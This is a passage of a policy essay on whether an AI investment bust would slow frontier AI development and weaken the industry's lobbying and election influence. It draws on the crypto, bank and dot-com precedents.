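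Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the speed-up shows research can go faster without faster growth in computing power, but that a bottleneck could still come a little later, when developers have many more AI researchers and not enough chips to test their ideas. A bust would make that bottleneck arrive sooner.

OpenAI's records also show an acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes these figures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026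 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch AI's figures for new chips show no such jump.

Whether loss is flat or falling, it is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trying tasks and getting feedback, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A developer that could no longer afford a larger pretraining run might still make its existing model considerably more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the jump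 itself is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

### The race between developers

*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) argues that slower construction, besides possibly delaying AI, would ease the race between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. MacCarthy and Klaus see that race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed.

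In this account, voters cause the slowdown by rejecting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. With fewer new data centers, training becomes more expensive, and a rival's spending is less likely to produce a model good enough to take a developer's customers. Developers can then spend less on training and use their chips to serve customers, which is how they earn revenue.

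An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Two developers are each deciding whether to train a new model. If only one trains, it takes $15 billion of business from the other. If both train, neither wins customers from the other, and each loses what it spent on training. The table gives the result for one developer.

| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't train | $0 | −$15 billion |
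| Trains for $10 billion | +$5 billion | −$10 billion |
| Trains for $20 billion | −$5 billion | −$20 billion |

If training costs $10 billion, it is the better choice in both columns, so both companies train and both lose $10 billion. At $14 billion, both would still train and would lose more money. At $20 billion, neither has a reason to train. MacCarthy and Klaus are right that a high enough cost ends the race, but the cost has to exceed the value of winning.

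Whereas voters who block data centers make computing power scarce, a bust could lower the cost of training by leaving data centers with too few tenants. If that cost fell to $5 billion, the race would be as hard to leave as before, unless the customers at stake had also become much less valuable. A bust would ease the race mainly by making funding so scarce that companies could not afford to train models even when it would be profitable.

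The value of winning is also disputed. MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and report that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If a company only sells software to businesses, this is a good reason to train less. But if a better model also speeds up the research behind the next one, as METR found at Anthropic, a lead is worth more than the customers it wins this year.

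Developers have discussed slowing down even without a bust. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains and acknowledged that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. Pachocki later proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In early December Kaplan was still discussing how to measure such limits, so the proposal is a long way from a working agreement.

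A bust could make an agreement easier to reach by reducing the number of developers who have to sign it. It could also make the remaining developers less reliable, because a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose by breaking the agreement if a better model might bring investors back.

### Delay and catch-up

A delay is less useful if developers later catch up. If spending stays flat for two years in the original example of the leading developer, effective compute grows about 18-fold instead of 110-fold, which leaves the developer about nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. If algorithms also improve only twofold a year, it ends up about 13 months behind. A two-year freeze therefore delays the developer by roughly a year at most. The delay is permanent if spending then resumes its old rate of growth, but much of it could disappear if investors return with enough money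 to buy all the chips they would have bought without the freeze.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this problem for deliberate limits on AI. If companies agree not to train better models but keep improving their algorithms, the unused improvements build up as an "overhang." Someone can steal them, or a company that breaks the agreement can use them to return quickly to close to the old trend.

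A bust would leave a different kind of overhang from an agreed pause, because developers would still be free to use new algorithms and would adopt most improvements as they found them. The overhang would instead consist of idle chips and ideas that need training runs nobody can afford. Developers could use both quickly once funding returned. But new investors could not quickly build the data centers and chip factories that the bust had prevented, and developers could not run two years of missed experiments in a month, so the catch-up would probably be incomplete.

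OpenAI may already have gone through something similar. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. By gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with far more computing power available. This would explain the sudden fall in its pretraining loss without AI systems having helped with the research. The timing fits, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, a long pause in one part of development ended in several months of very fast progress.

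Even so, a temporary delay can be useful. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang does harm on balance only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Some work takes time no matter how many people do it, and Illinois's audits of frontier developers don't start until 2028. A nine-month delay could move a model from mid-2027 into 2028, when auditors would have to look at it.

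A fast recovery would put those auditors under pressure. A developer that made up a nine-month delay within a year would make 21 months' worth of progress between yearly audits. The auditors would cope better if they had used the bust to prepare, but many of the safety researchers whose help they would need depend on funding that a bust would reduce.

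## Would a bust weaken the industry's political influence?

Slower development would give regulators more time, but they could do little with it if the industry could still block or weaken new rules. Remmelt expected a bust to leave AI executives too short of money and attention to resist such rules. Yet banks after 2008 and cryptocurrency companies after 2022 lost large sums and public trust, and both were soon spending more on politics than before.

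### Money, access, expertise and fear

AI companies pay lobbyists and fund election ads, and a bust could make that harder. But lawmakers listen to the industry for other reasons too. Executives know officials personally, and companies know more about their models than any agency does. A member of Congress may also worry that a new rule will cost jobs, even without being lobbied. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that politicians who want a healthy economy try to keep companies content because companies decide where to invest and whom to hire.

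Access to officials depends more on who holds office than on share prices. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. A bust would embarrass AI executives, but it might also get them more meetings, because officials would want to know which companies were about to fail. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the heads of nine large banks met the Treasury secretary, and their banks received $125 billion from the government.

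The industry's advantage in expertise might shrink. Developers would lay off engineers and policy staff, and the government, which can't match their salaries today, could hire some of them. But agencies would need the budget to do so, and the companies would still have the models.

A bust could make lawmakers more or less afraid of harming the economy. During a boom, a company can threaten to build its data centers somewhere else. That threat no longer works once the company has stopped building, though it can still promise to start again if lawmakers don't regulate it. If the bust were confined to the industry, many lawmakers might think there was little left to protect. In an economy-wide crisis, they would hesitate to do anything that might eliminate more jobs, and the industry might have more influence than before.

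### What the industry spends

Lobbying by AI companies is growing quickly from a low level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million combined, and Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter for a wider group of 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations.

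The industry spends more on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs have reported only $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The rest is probably pledges and money held by an affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

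Its strategy comes from the cryptocurrency industry. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth explains that the ads are meant to teach politicians that opposing the industry is dangerous and supporting it is beneficial, rather than to win voters over to the industry's view of AI. An ad can therefore attack a candidate over something unrelated to AI.

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit had raised over $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That includes $20 million from Anthropic, which stipulated that the group could not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* tracks spending by the network's super PACs.

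Meta gave $65 million to four committees of its own, which supported AI-friendly candidates from both parties. It then took back $25 million over the summer (Anastasakos, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026). In California, technology companies provided at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races (CalMatters, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, 2026).

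| Network | Main donors | Election money, 2025–26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, technology investors ($50 million); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | $37.6 million spent in 50 races | Citation Needed |
| Public First | Its parent nonprofit; Anthropic staff | $23.3 million spent in 14 races by late October | Citation Needed |
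| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million given, $25 million taken back | Anastasakos |

### How the candidates did in November 2026

The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who cosponsored the RAISE Act. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary for Congress in June, more than two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

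Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries by July, CNBC reported. Many of them would have won anyway. In the general election, the network mostly supported candidates in safe seats. The only close race it spent heavily on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent about $5 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline," according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

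Crypto and AI super PACs together were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

These losses don't prove that voters punished AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress and most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, including those on the safety side. But opponents did use the industry's support against candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina candidate, for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology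 companies, and it counted ads without measuring their effect. Still, campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so they probably expected these ads to work.

Donors had started pulling back before the vote. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to Hashim and Irwin. AI investment was at a record high at the time, so donors' embarrassment did more than any shortage of funds to reduce the industry's election money in 2026. A bust might even remove the restraint of employee pressure. OpenAI's employees could risk objecting because other companies wanted to hire them, and they would probably be quieter in a year of layoffs.

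### How far revenue could fall

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. Spread over a two-year election cycle, that is $90 million a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia kept lobbying at their third-quarter pace, they would spend another $30 million a year. The total, $120 million, is small beside the American AI market, which by some measures has passed $100 billion in revenue this year:

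$120 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.12%

If the industry were willing to spend up to 1% of its revenue on politics, its revenue could fall by 88%, to $12 billion, before it had to cut its political spending. That revenue would be less than a third of the $41 billion that Campaign Legal Center gives for 2025. No forecast of an AI bust in the sources above comes close to an 88% drop.

The comparison is rough because some of the gifts came from private fortunes and Nvidia earns much of its revenue abroad. It also ignores losses, which make political spending look even smaller. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses $7.5 million about every 90 minutes. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 would reach $65 million, the amount of its election money, in about four hours.

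Companies also rarely stop lobbying once they have started. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra found that more than nine in ten American companies that lobbied in one year lobbied again the next. They attributed this partly to the cost of getting started, since a company has to find lobbyists and build relationships before it gets anything in return.

A bankrupt developer would need a court's permission to spend money outside its ordinary business, and its creditors would probably object to campaign donations. Election money is also more vulnerable than lobbying because so few people provide it. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about 93% of what Leading the Future's super PACs raised. If those donors lost interest or lost much of their wealth, the network could barely continue.

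The safety side has the same weakness. Anthropic employees provided $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that Public First's lead super PAC had raised by the end of September, according to the donor list in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

### Banks after 2008

The financial crisis ruined some of the largest firms on Wall Street without reducing the industry's lobbying. Finance, insurance and real estate companies spent roughly $420 million on federal lobbying in 2007 and about $470 million in 2009, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money. They had more reason to lobby in 2009 because Congress was about to rewrite their rules.

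Banks that had lobbied also received more government support in the bailout. In *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* (2013), Blau, Brough and Thomas found that for every dollar a bank had spent on lobbying in the five years before the bailout, it received between $486 and $586 in support. This is a correlation, and the banks that lobbied most may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure.

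The financial industry could not stop the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. But the act left agencies to write nearly 400 rules, and by the time they did, most people had stopped paying attention. One was the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found that members of the public had sent thousands of letters about the rule, most of them copies of a form letter. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93% of federal agencies' meetings on it.

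Agencies were slow to write the rules. By July 2013 they had missed about three-fifths of the deadlines that had passed, according to a count by the law firm Davis Polk. The political scientist Kevin Young argued that year, in *Financial industry groups' adaptation to the post-crisis regulatory environment*, that finance lobbyists could no longer veto reforms the public was watching, so they worked instead on delaying them and shaping the details.

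Banks later got part of the Dodd-Frank Act reversed. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill. The bill would have removed most of a requirement that banks move some risky trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. Congress passed that change in December 2014 as part of a large spending bill.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business usually wins when few voters are watching, because lobbying and expertise count for most then, and loses more often when an issue becomes prominent. A bust makes an issue prominent for a year or two. After a crash in AI shares, the industry might lose a public vote on requiring safety audits, but it could recover some of the loss later, when an agency decides who counts as an independent auditor. Advocates of audits would therefore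 want as many of those details as possible in the law itself.

### Cryptocurrency after FTX

The cryptocurrency industry is the closest precedent for AI, partly because some of the people involved in AI also paid for crypto's political recovery. The combined value of all cryptocurrencies fell from a peak of about $3 trillion in November 2021 to around $800 billion at the end of 2022.

The worst losses began in May 2022 with TerraUSD, a stablecoin, or token meant to hold a fixed price, in this case one dollar. No dollar reserves backed it. Instead, holders could exchange each token for a dollar's worth of a second cryptocurrency, Luna. When many did so at once, the system created vast amounts of new Luna, and the prices of both collapsed. Investors lost about $40 billion, and crypto lenders such as Celsius and Voyager failed within weeks.

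In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, one of the largest exchanges. It could not pay them because it had passed their deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, about $8 billion short. Bankman-Fried had been among the largest donors in that month's midterm elections and had lobbied for a crypto bill in Congress. Prosecutors later alleged that more than $100 million of customers' money had gone into political donations.

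Congress passed no major crypto law in the two years after the crypto crash, even though conditions for strict laws were unusually favorable. The industry had lost most of its value, hundreds of thousands of people had lost savings, and its best-known lobbyist was about to go to prison.

Regulators used the laws they already had. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 46 crypto enforcement actions in 2023, up from 30 the year before, according to the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. That June, the SEC sued the two largest exchanges, Binance and Coinbase. In November, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and Binance pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

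The industry meanwhile increased its political spending. Coinbase's revenue fell from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022, and it laid off more than a thousand people. Yet it more than doubled its federal lobbying that year, from about $1.5 million to $3.4 million. Being sued probably made political spending look like a better investment, since a friendlier SEC could save the company's whole business.

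In December 2023, thirteen months after FTX failed, a super PAC called Fairshake announced that it and two affiliates had raised $78 million. The main donors were Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Crypto prices had partly recovered by then, but Coinbase's revenue had not. Coinbase gave about $46 million over the following months, roughly 1.5% of its 2023 revenue, which is a much larger share than the AI industry spends on politics today.

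Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, about 5% of the $2.7 billion recorded for all super PACs (FEC, 2025). They spent around $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the committee responsible for crypto bills. The ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took the credit. Fairshake also claimed a win rate of 91%.

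Both claims are weaker than they sound. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state Trump won by 11, so he might well have lost without the ads. White points out that Fairshake pads its record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. But politicians who believed Fairshake could decide elections had reason to be careful about opposing it, whether or not they were right.

The crypto industry got most of what it wanted in 2025. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal crypto law, which the Senate had passed 68 to 30 with 18 Democrats in favor. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to hold a dollar of cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, for each dollar of coins. That rule would have prevented a stablecoin like TerraUSD, so the crash did influence the law. The act also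 gave stablecoin issuers the federal approval they had long wanted. These gains were not all due to Fairshake, because Trump had courted crypto voters and his family had gone into the crypto business.

The crash therefore led to about two years of strict enforcement, which ended when a new administration took over, and then to a law that the industry welcomed. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened 32 months after FTX failed, and the industry had its proposal ready.

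Fairshake's reputation suffered in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost, by White's count. Brown won his Senate race even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning.

### How AI differs from cryptocurrency

Few voters cared about crypto in 2024, so Fairshake could spend heavily without provoking anyone. AI companies do not have this advantage. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers near them. If Culpepper is right, money buys less influence on a subject people already have opinions about, and a bust that cost them their savings would strengthen those opinions. In this respect, Remmelt's hopes look better founded for AI than they would have been for crypto.

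The AI industry is also divided. Anthropic and its staff pay for much of the opposition to Leading the Future, while no large crypto company funded a campaign against Fairshake. A bust might weaken Leading the Future's opponents first, since its donors Andreessen and Horowitz, unlike Anthropic's staff, have investments in many industries.

On the other hand, lawmakers had little reason to fear for the economy when crypto collapsed. Hardly any banks or pension funds depended on it, and regulators could sue its largest companies without risking a recession. Regulators would have to think harder before suing OpenAI if a judgment could set off defaults on data center loans. A failed AI developer would find it harder than Coinbase did to wait out a downturn, because it would still owe billions for computing power. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would survive, and they have the larger lobbying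 operations.

Crypto companies also needed Congress to act, because without a law they could not be sure their products were legal. AI developers can already sell their models. Those that oppose regulation mostly need to stop bills, and 41 Senate votes are usually enough for that. But they need Congress to pass a federal law to override the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and public anger after a bust would make the votes for it harder to find.

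## What lawmakers did after the dot-com crash

Congress responded more strictly to the dot-com crash than to the later crypto crash, but the law it passed covered company accounting. Rules for the internet itself mostly loosened. During the same years, a new president took office and terrorists attacked New York and Washington, so the crash was not the only influence on either change.

### From the peak to the law

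The Nasdaq peaked on March 10, 2000, and by late September 2001 it had lost about 70% of its value. Congress had still passed no major new rules for financial markets, and did so only in response to two accounting scandals.

Enron, an energy trading company, had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief ran. In autumn 2001 it admitted overstating its profits, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, which gave the auditor good reason to keep its client happy.

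WorldCom, the country's second-largest long-distance phone company, used a simpler trick, disguising costs as investments. If a company pays $1 billion to use other companies' phone lines, it should subtract the whole amount from that year's profit. If it instead records the payment as equipment that will last ten years, it subtracts only $100 million that year, and its profit looks $900 million higher. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom announced that it had done this with $3.8 billion of costs. It went bankrupt on July 21, in the largest US bankruptcy up to then.

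| Date | Event | Months after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2000 | Nasdaq peaks | 0 |
| May 2000 | Federal Trade Commission asks Congress for an online privacy law | 2 |
| October 4, 2001 | Its new chairman drops the request | 19 |
| December 2, 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy | 21 |
| March 2002 | Federal Communications Commission exempts cable internet from phone companies' duties | 24 |
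| June 25, 2002 | WorldCom reveals its false accounts | 28 |
| July 30, 2002 | President George W. Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 29 |
| October 9, 2002 | Nasdaq reaches its low, down 78% | 31 |
| August 5, 2005 | Federal Communications Commission frees phone companies' broadband from sharing rules | 65 |

Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nearly 29 months after the peak, but only eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Share prices had started rising a week earlier, but by October they were back near their July low.

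### How WorldCom revived the bill

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) traces the bill's progress. The House passed a mild version in April 2002, by 334 votes to 90, after one day of debate. Senate Democrats wanted something stricter, but they had a majority of only one and needed some Republican support. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the banking committee, took until the end of May to write a bill that all the Democrats on his committee could accept. Republicans then proposed more than a hundred amendments.

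A compromise got the bill through committee in June by 17 votes to 4, but it still seemed likely to stall. The Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought the public had lost interest in Enron.

After WorldCom's announcement, Daschle predicted 80 votes for the bill and moved it up to July. Senator Phil Gramm, who had led the opposition, stopped trying to block a vote. The Senate passed it 97 to 0 on July 15. Ten days later the final version, which kept most of the Senate's stricter text, passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0.

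Lobbying against the bill collapsed too. Accountants had defeated similar rules in 2000, and the US Chamber of Commerce was fighting several parts of the Senate bill. Romano quotes a trade newspaper as saying that the accountants' lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported the bill, perhaps to distance its members from the scandals. Republicans also worried about looking soft on corporate crime in the November elections.

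This episode supports Remmelt's expectation that an industry in disgrace will struggle to resist new rules. But the disgrace came from fraud rather than the crash. The bill's opponents were still delaying it in May 2002, when the Nasdaq had already fallen by about two-thirds.

### What the Act required

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the accounting profession largely policed itself. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit publicly traded companies. It also barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Andersen had sold consulting to Enron while auditing it.

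A company's chief executive and finance chief now had to certify its accounts personally, which made it harder for them to blame a subordinate. An executive who willfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Section 404 of the Act requires managers to report each year on whether their company's internal controls work, and an outside auditor must check their assessment. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as having a second person approve every large payment. Section 404 became one of the Act's most disputed requirements. *Remarks at the COMMIT Forum* (2012), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "infamous."

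The Act also required the directors who oversee a company's audit to be independent of its management, banned most company loans to executives, and called for more disclosure of off-balance-sheet transactions, which had been central to the Enron fraud. Ramzanali notes that AI companies also use separate entities to finance data centers, which is legal if they disclose it properly.

None of this regulated the internet. A publicly traded online bookstore had to keep honest accounts, just as a publicly traded steelmaker did, but it could still do almost anything with its customers' data. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to companies that have sold securities to the public, so they don't apply to OpenAI, which is still private. The Act doesn't regulate how AI developers test their models for danger.

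### Was it the crash or the fraud?

Romano concludes that financial turmoil seems necessary for new market regulation but isn't sufficient. On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell further in one day than ever before, but Congress added little regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted control over trading in financial derivatives for years, and it tried and failed to use the crash to get it. No major corporate scandal coincided with the crash.

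Lawmakers don't always need a scandal to act, though. In 1921 Congress passed the first federal law on trading in grain futures after farm prices collapsed. Farmers had wanted such a law for years and had just helped elect a new majority. Romano also cites the historian Stuart Banner, who found that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries Britain and the United States adopted new securities laws only after share prices fell. Many other price falls led to no new law.

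Gallup polls that Romano collected help separate the two causes. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business was 29% in June 2000, 28% in June 2001 and 20% in June 2002. The S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, fell by roughly a sixth between the first two polls and a fifth between the last two. Confidence therefore fell by one percentage point before the scandals and eight points after them, although the stock market losses were similar. Share prices alone can hardly explain that difference, though Romano suspects that confidence follows them, and the two did tend to move together over the whole period from 1990.

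Television news also turned to corporate scandals, which made up 77% of the business stories on the main evening news programs from January to July 2002, up from 11% in the same months of 2001. More than four-fifths of the scandal stories presented the government as the source of a solution.

Still, there might have been no WorldCom scandal without the crash. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explained why to the Senate on the day Bush signed the Act. In *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002), he said that phone companies had borrowed heavily to build networks because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year, so in two years it grew fourfold rather than nearly 160-fold. Companies could not earn enough to repay their debts, and some committed fraud to hide this.

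Powell told the Senate Commerce Committee that WorldCom's shares had already fallen from over $60 to around $1 by the day before anyone outside knew about the false accounts (hearing record, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006). Falling prices also added to the pressure on Congress, and several senators cited the market's losses that July as a reason to act quickly.

Most likely, the crash made a law possible and the frauds determined when it passed and what it covered. If so, a fall in AI shares that exposed no wrongdoing might leave Congress as passive as it was after the 1987 crash, or in the first 20 months after March 2000.

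### Romano's criticism and the defense

Most of the Act's ideas predated the scandals. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission until early 2001, had tried to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients, but the accountants and their allies in Congress blocked the strictest version of his plan. After Enron failed, Democrats turned to Levitt and his former chief accountant for advice. Romano, who uses Kingdon's theory, considers Levitt a textbook example of someone who was ready when a policy window opened.

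Romano thinks this is a poor way to make law. She objects to the requirements for independent audit committees and certified accounts, the limits on consulting, and the ban on executive loans. She argues that Congress ignored studies suggesting these four measures would do little for investors. Senators barely discussed any of them except the consulting limits. Only 28 mentioned any of the other three on the Senate floor, almost always in a list of things they liked about the bill. The Senate added the loan ban without debate, a few days after Bush urged companies to stop making such loans.

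The costs fell most heavily on small companies. One study that Romano cites found that the number of companies withdrawing their shares from public trading almost doubled after the Act. She wanted the four requirements to be optional, and thought emergency laws should expire unless Congress renewed them after a calmer debate. In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress partly addressed complaints about cost by exempting many newly listed companies from the auditor's check on internal controls.

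Defenders of the Act accepted part of this criticism. In *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006), the law professor J. Robert Brown conceded that the Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not examined the bill in the usual way. But he thought the Act appeared to have improved how companies were run, and that nobody yet had conclusive evidence on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded their benefits. In his view, the attacks were so fierce partly because the Act rejected a theory, popular among law professors, that companies and states will arrive at good rules if left alone. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also questioned Romano's verdict.

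Brown's reply is fair, though limited. A rushed law can still be good, and Romano was writing less than three years after this one passed. Her criticism also leaves out the new board overseeing auditors, which was arguably the Act's biggest change and was the subject the House debated most.

The episode supports Ramzanali's advice to prepare, since Levitt's plan had failed in normal times and passed in a crisis because it was ready. But it also complicates that advice. Ramzanali expects a hurried Congress to drop ambitious reforms, whereas in 2002 the hurry helped the stricter bill beat the milder one. The hurry also meant few people checked the details. If Congress took up a ready-made bill on AI audits after a scandal, it might pass the bill without anyone but the drafters having checked it for mistakes.

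A scandal can even help pass a bill that has little to do with it. A bill to limit political donations had been stuck in Congress before Enron failed, and Bush signed it in March 2002. Enron had been a large donor, but its donations had not caused its bankruptcy, and Romano calls the passage of this law the most opportunistic use of the scandal. Remmelt's plan to restrict frontier AI through rules that people support for other reasons relies on similar opportunism.

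### Online privacy

While Congress was tightening the rules on accounts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, changed its mind about regulating websites. Its report to Congress, *Privacy Online* (FTC, 2000), used a survey from February and March 2000, just as the Nasdaq peaked. Of 335 randomly chosen commercial sites, 97% collected personal information, such as email addresses. Only 20% of those followed, even partly, all four of the practices that the FTC considered basic:

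- **Notice:** telling visitors what information the site collects and how it uses it.
- **Choice:** letting them refuse uses beyond the one they gave the information for.
- **Access:** letting them see the information and correct it.
- **Security:** taking reasonable steps to protect it.

The FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law requiring all four practices. A year earlier, it had wanted to give companies more time to regulate themselves.

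The FTC's case for regulation depended partly on the boom. It described online shopping as growing exponentially but argued that distrust was holding it back, citing an estimate that this could cost $18 billion in sales by 2002. On this view, privacy rules would help the industry grow.

The proposal was controversial even then. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed." At a hearing that May, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in some kind of law, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*, but Congress did not pass one.

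On October 4, 2001, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was too soon for an online privacy law (Muris, 2001). He pointed out that banks, under a 1999 law, had just sent their customers many privacy notices that hardly anyone could understand. He also saw little sense in regulating only websites when companies collected more information offline. And because the internet was growing more slowly, he thought it more important to know what a law would cost.

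The slump was therefore one of his reasons, but probably not the main one. He put more weight on what the FTC could do under existing laws, and said the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". He promised to increase the agency's resources for privacy by 50% and proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketing.

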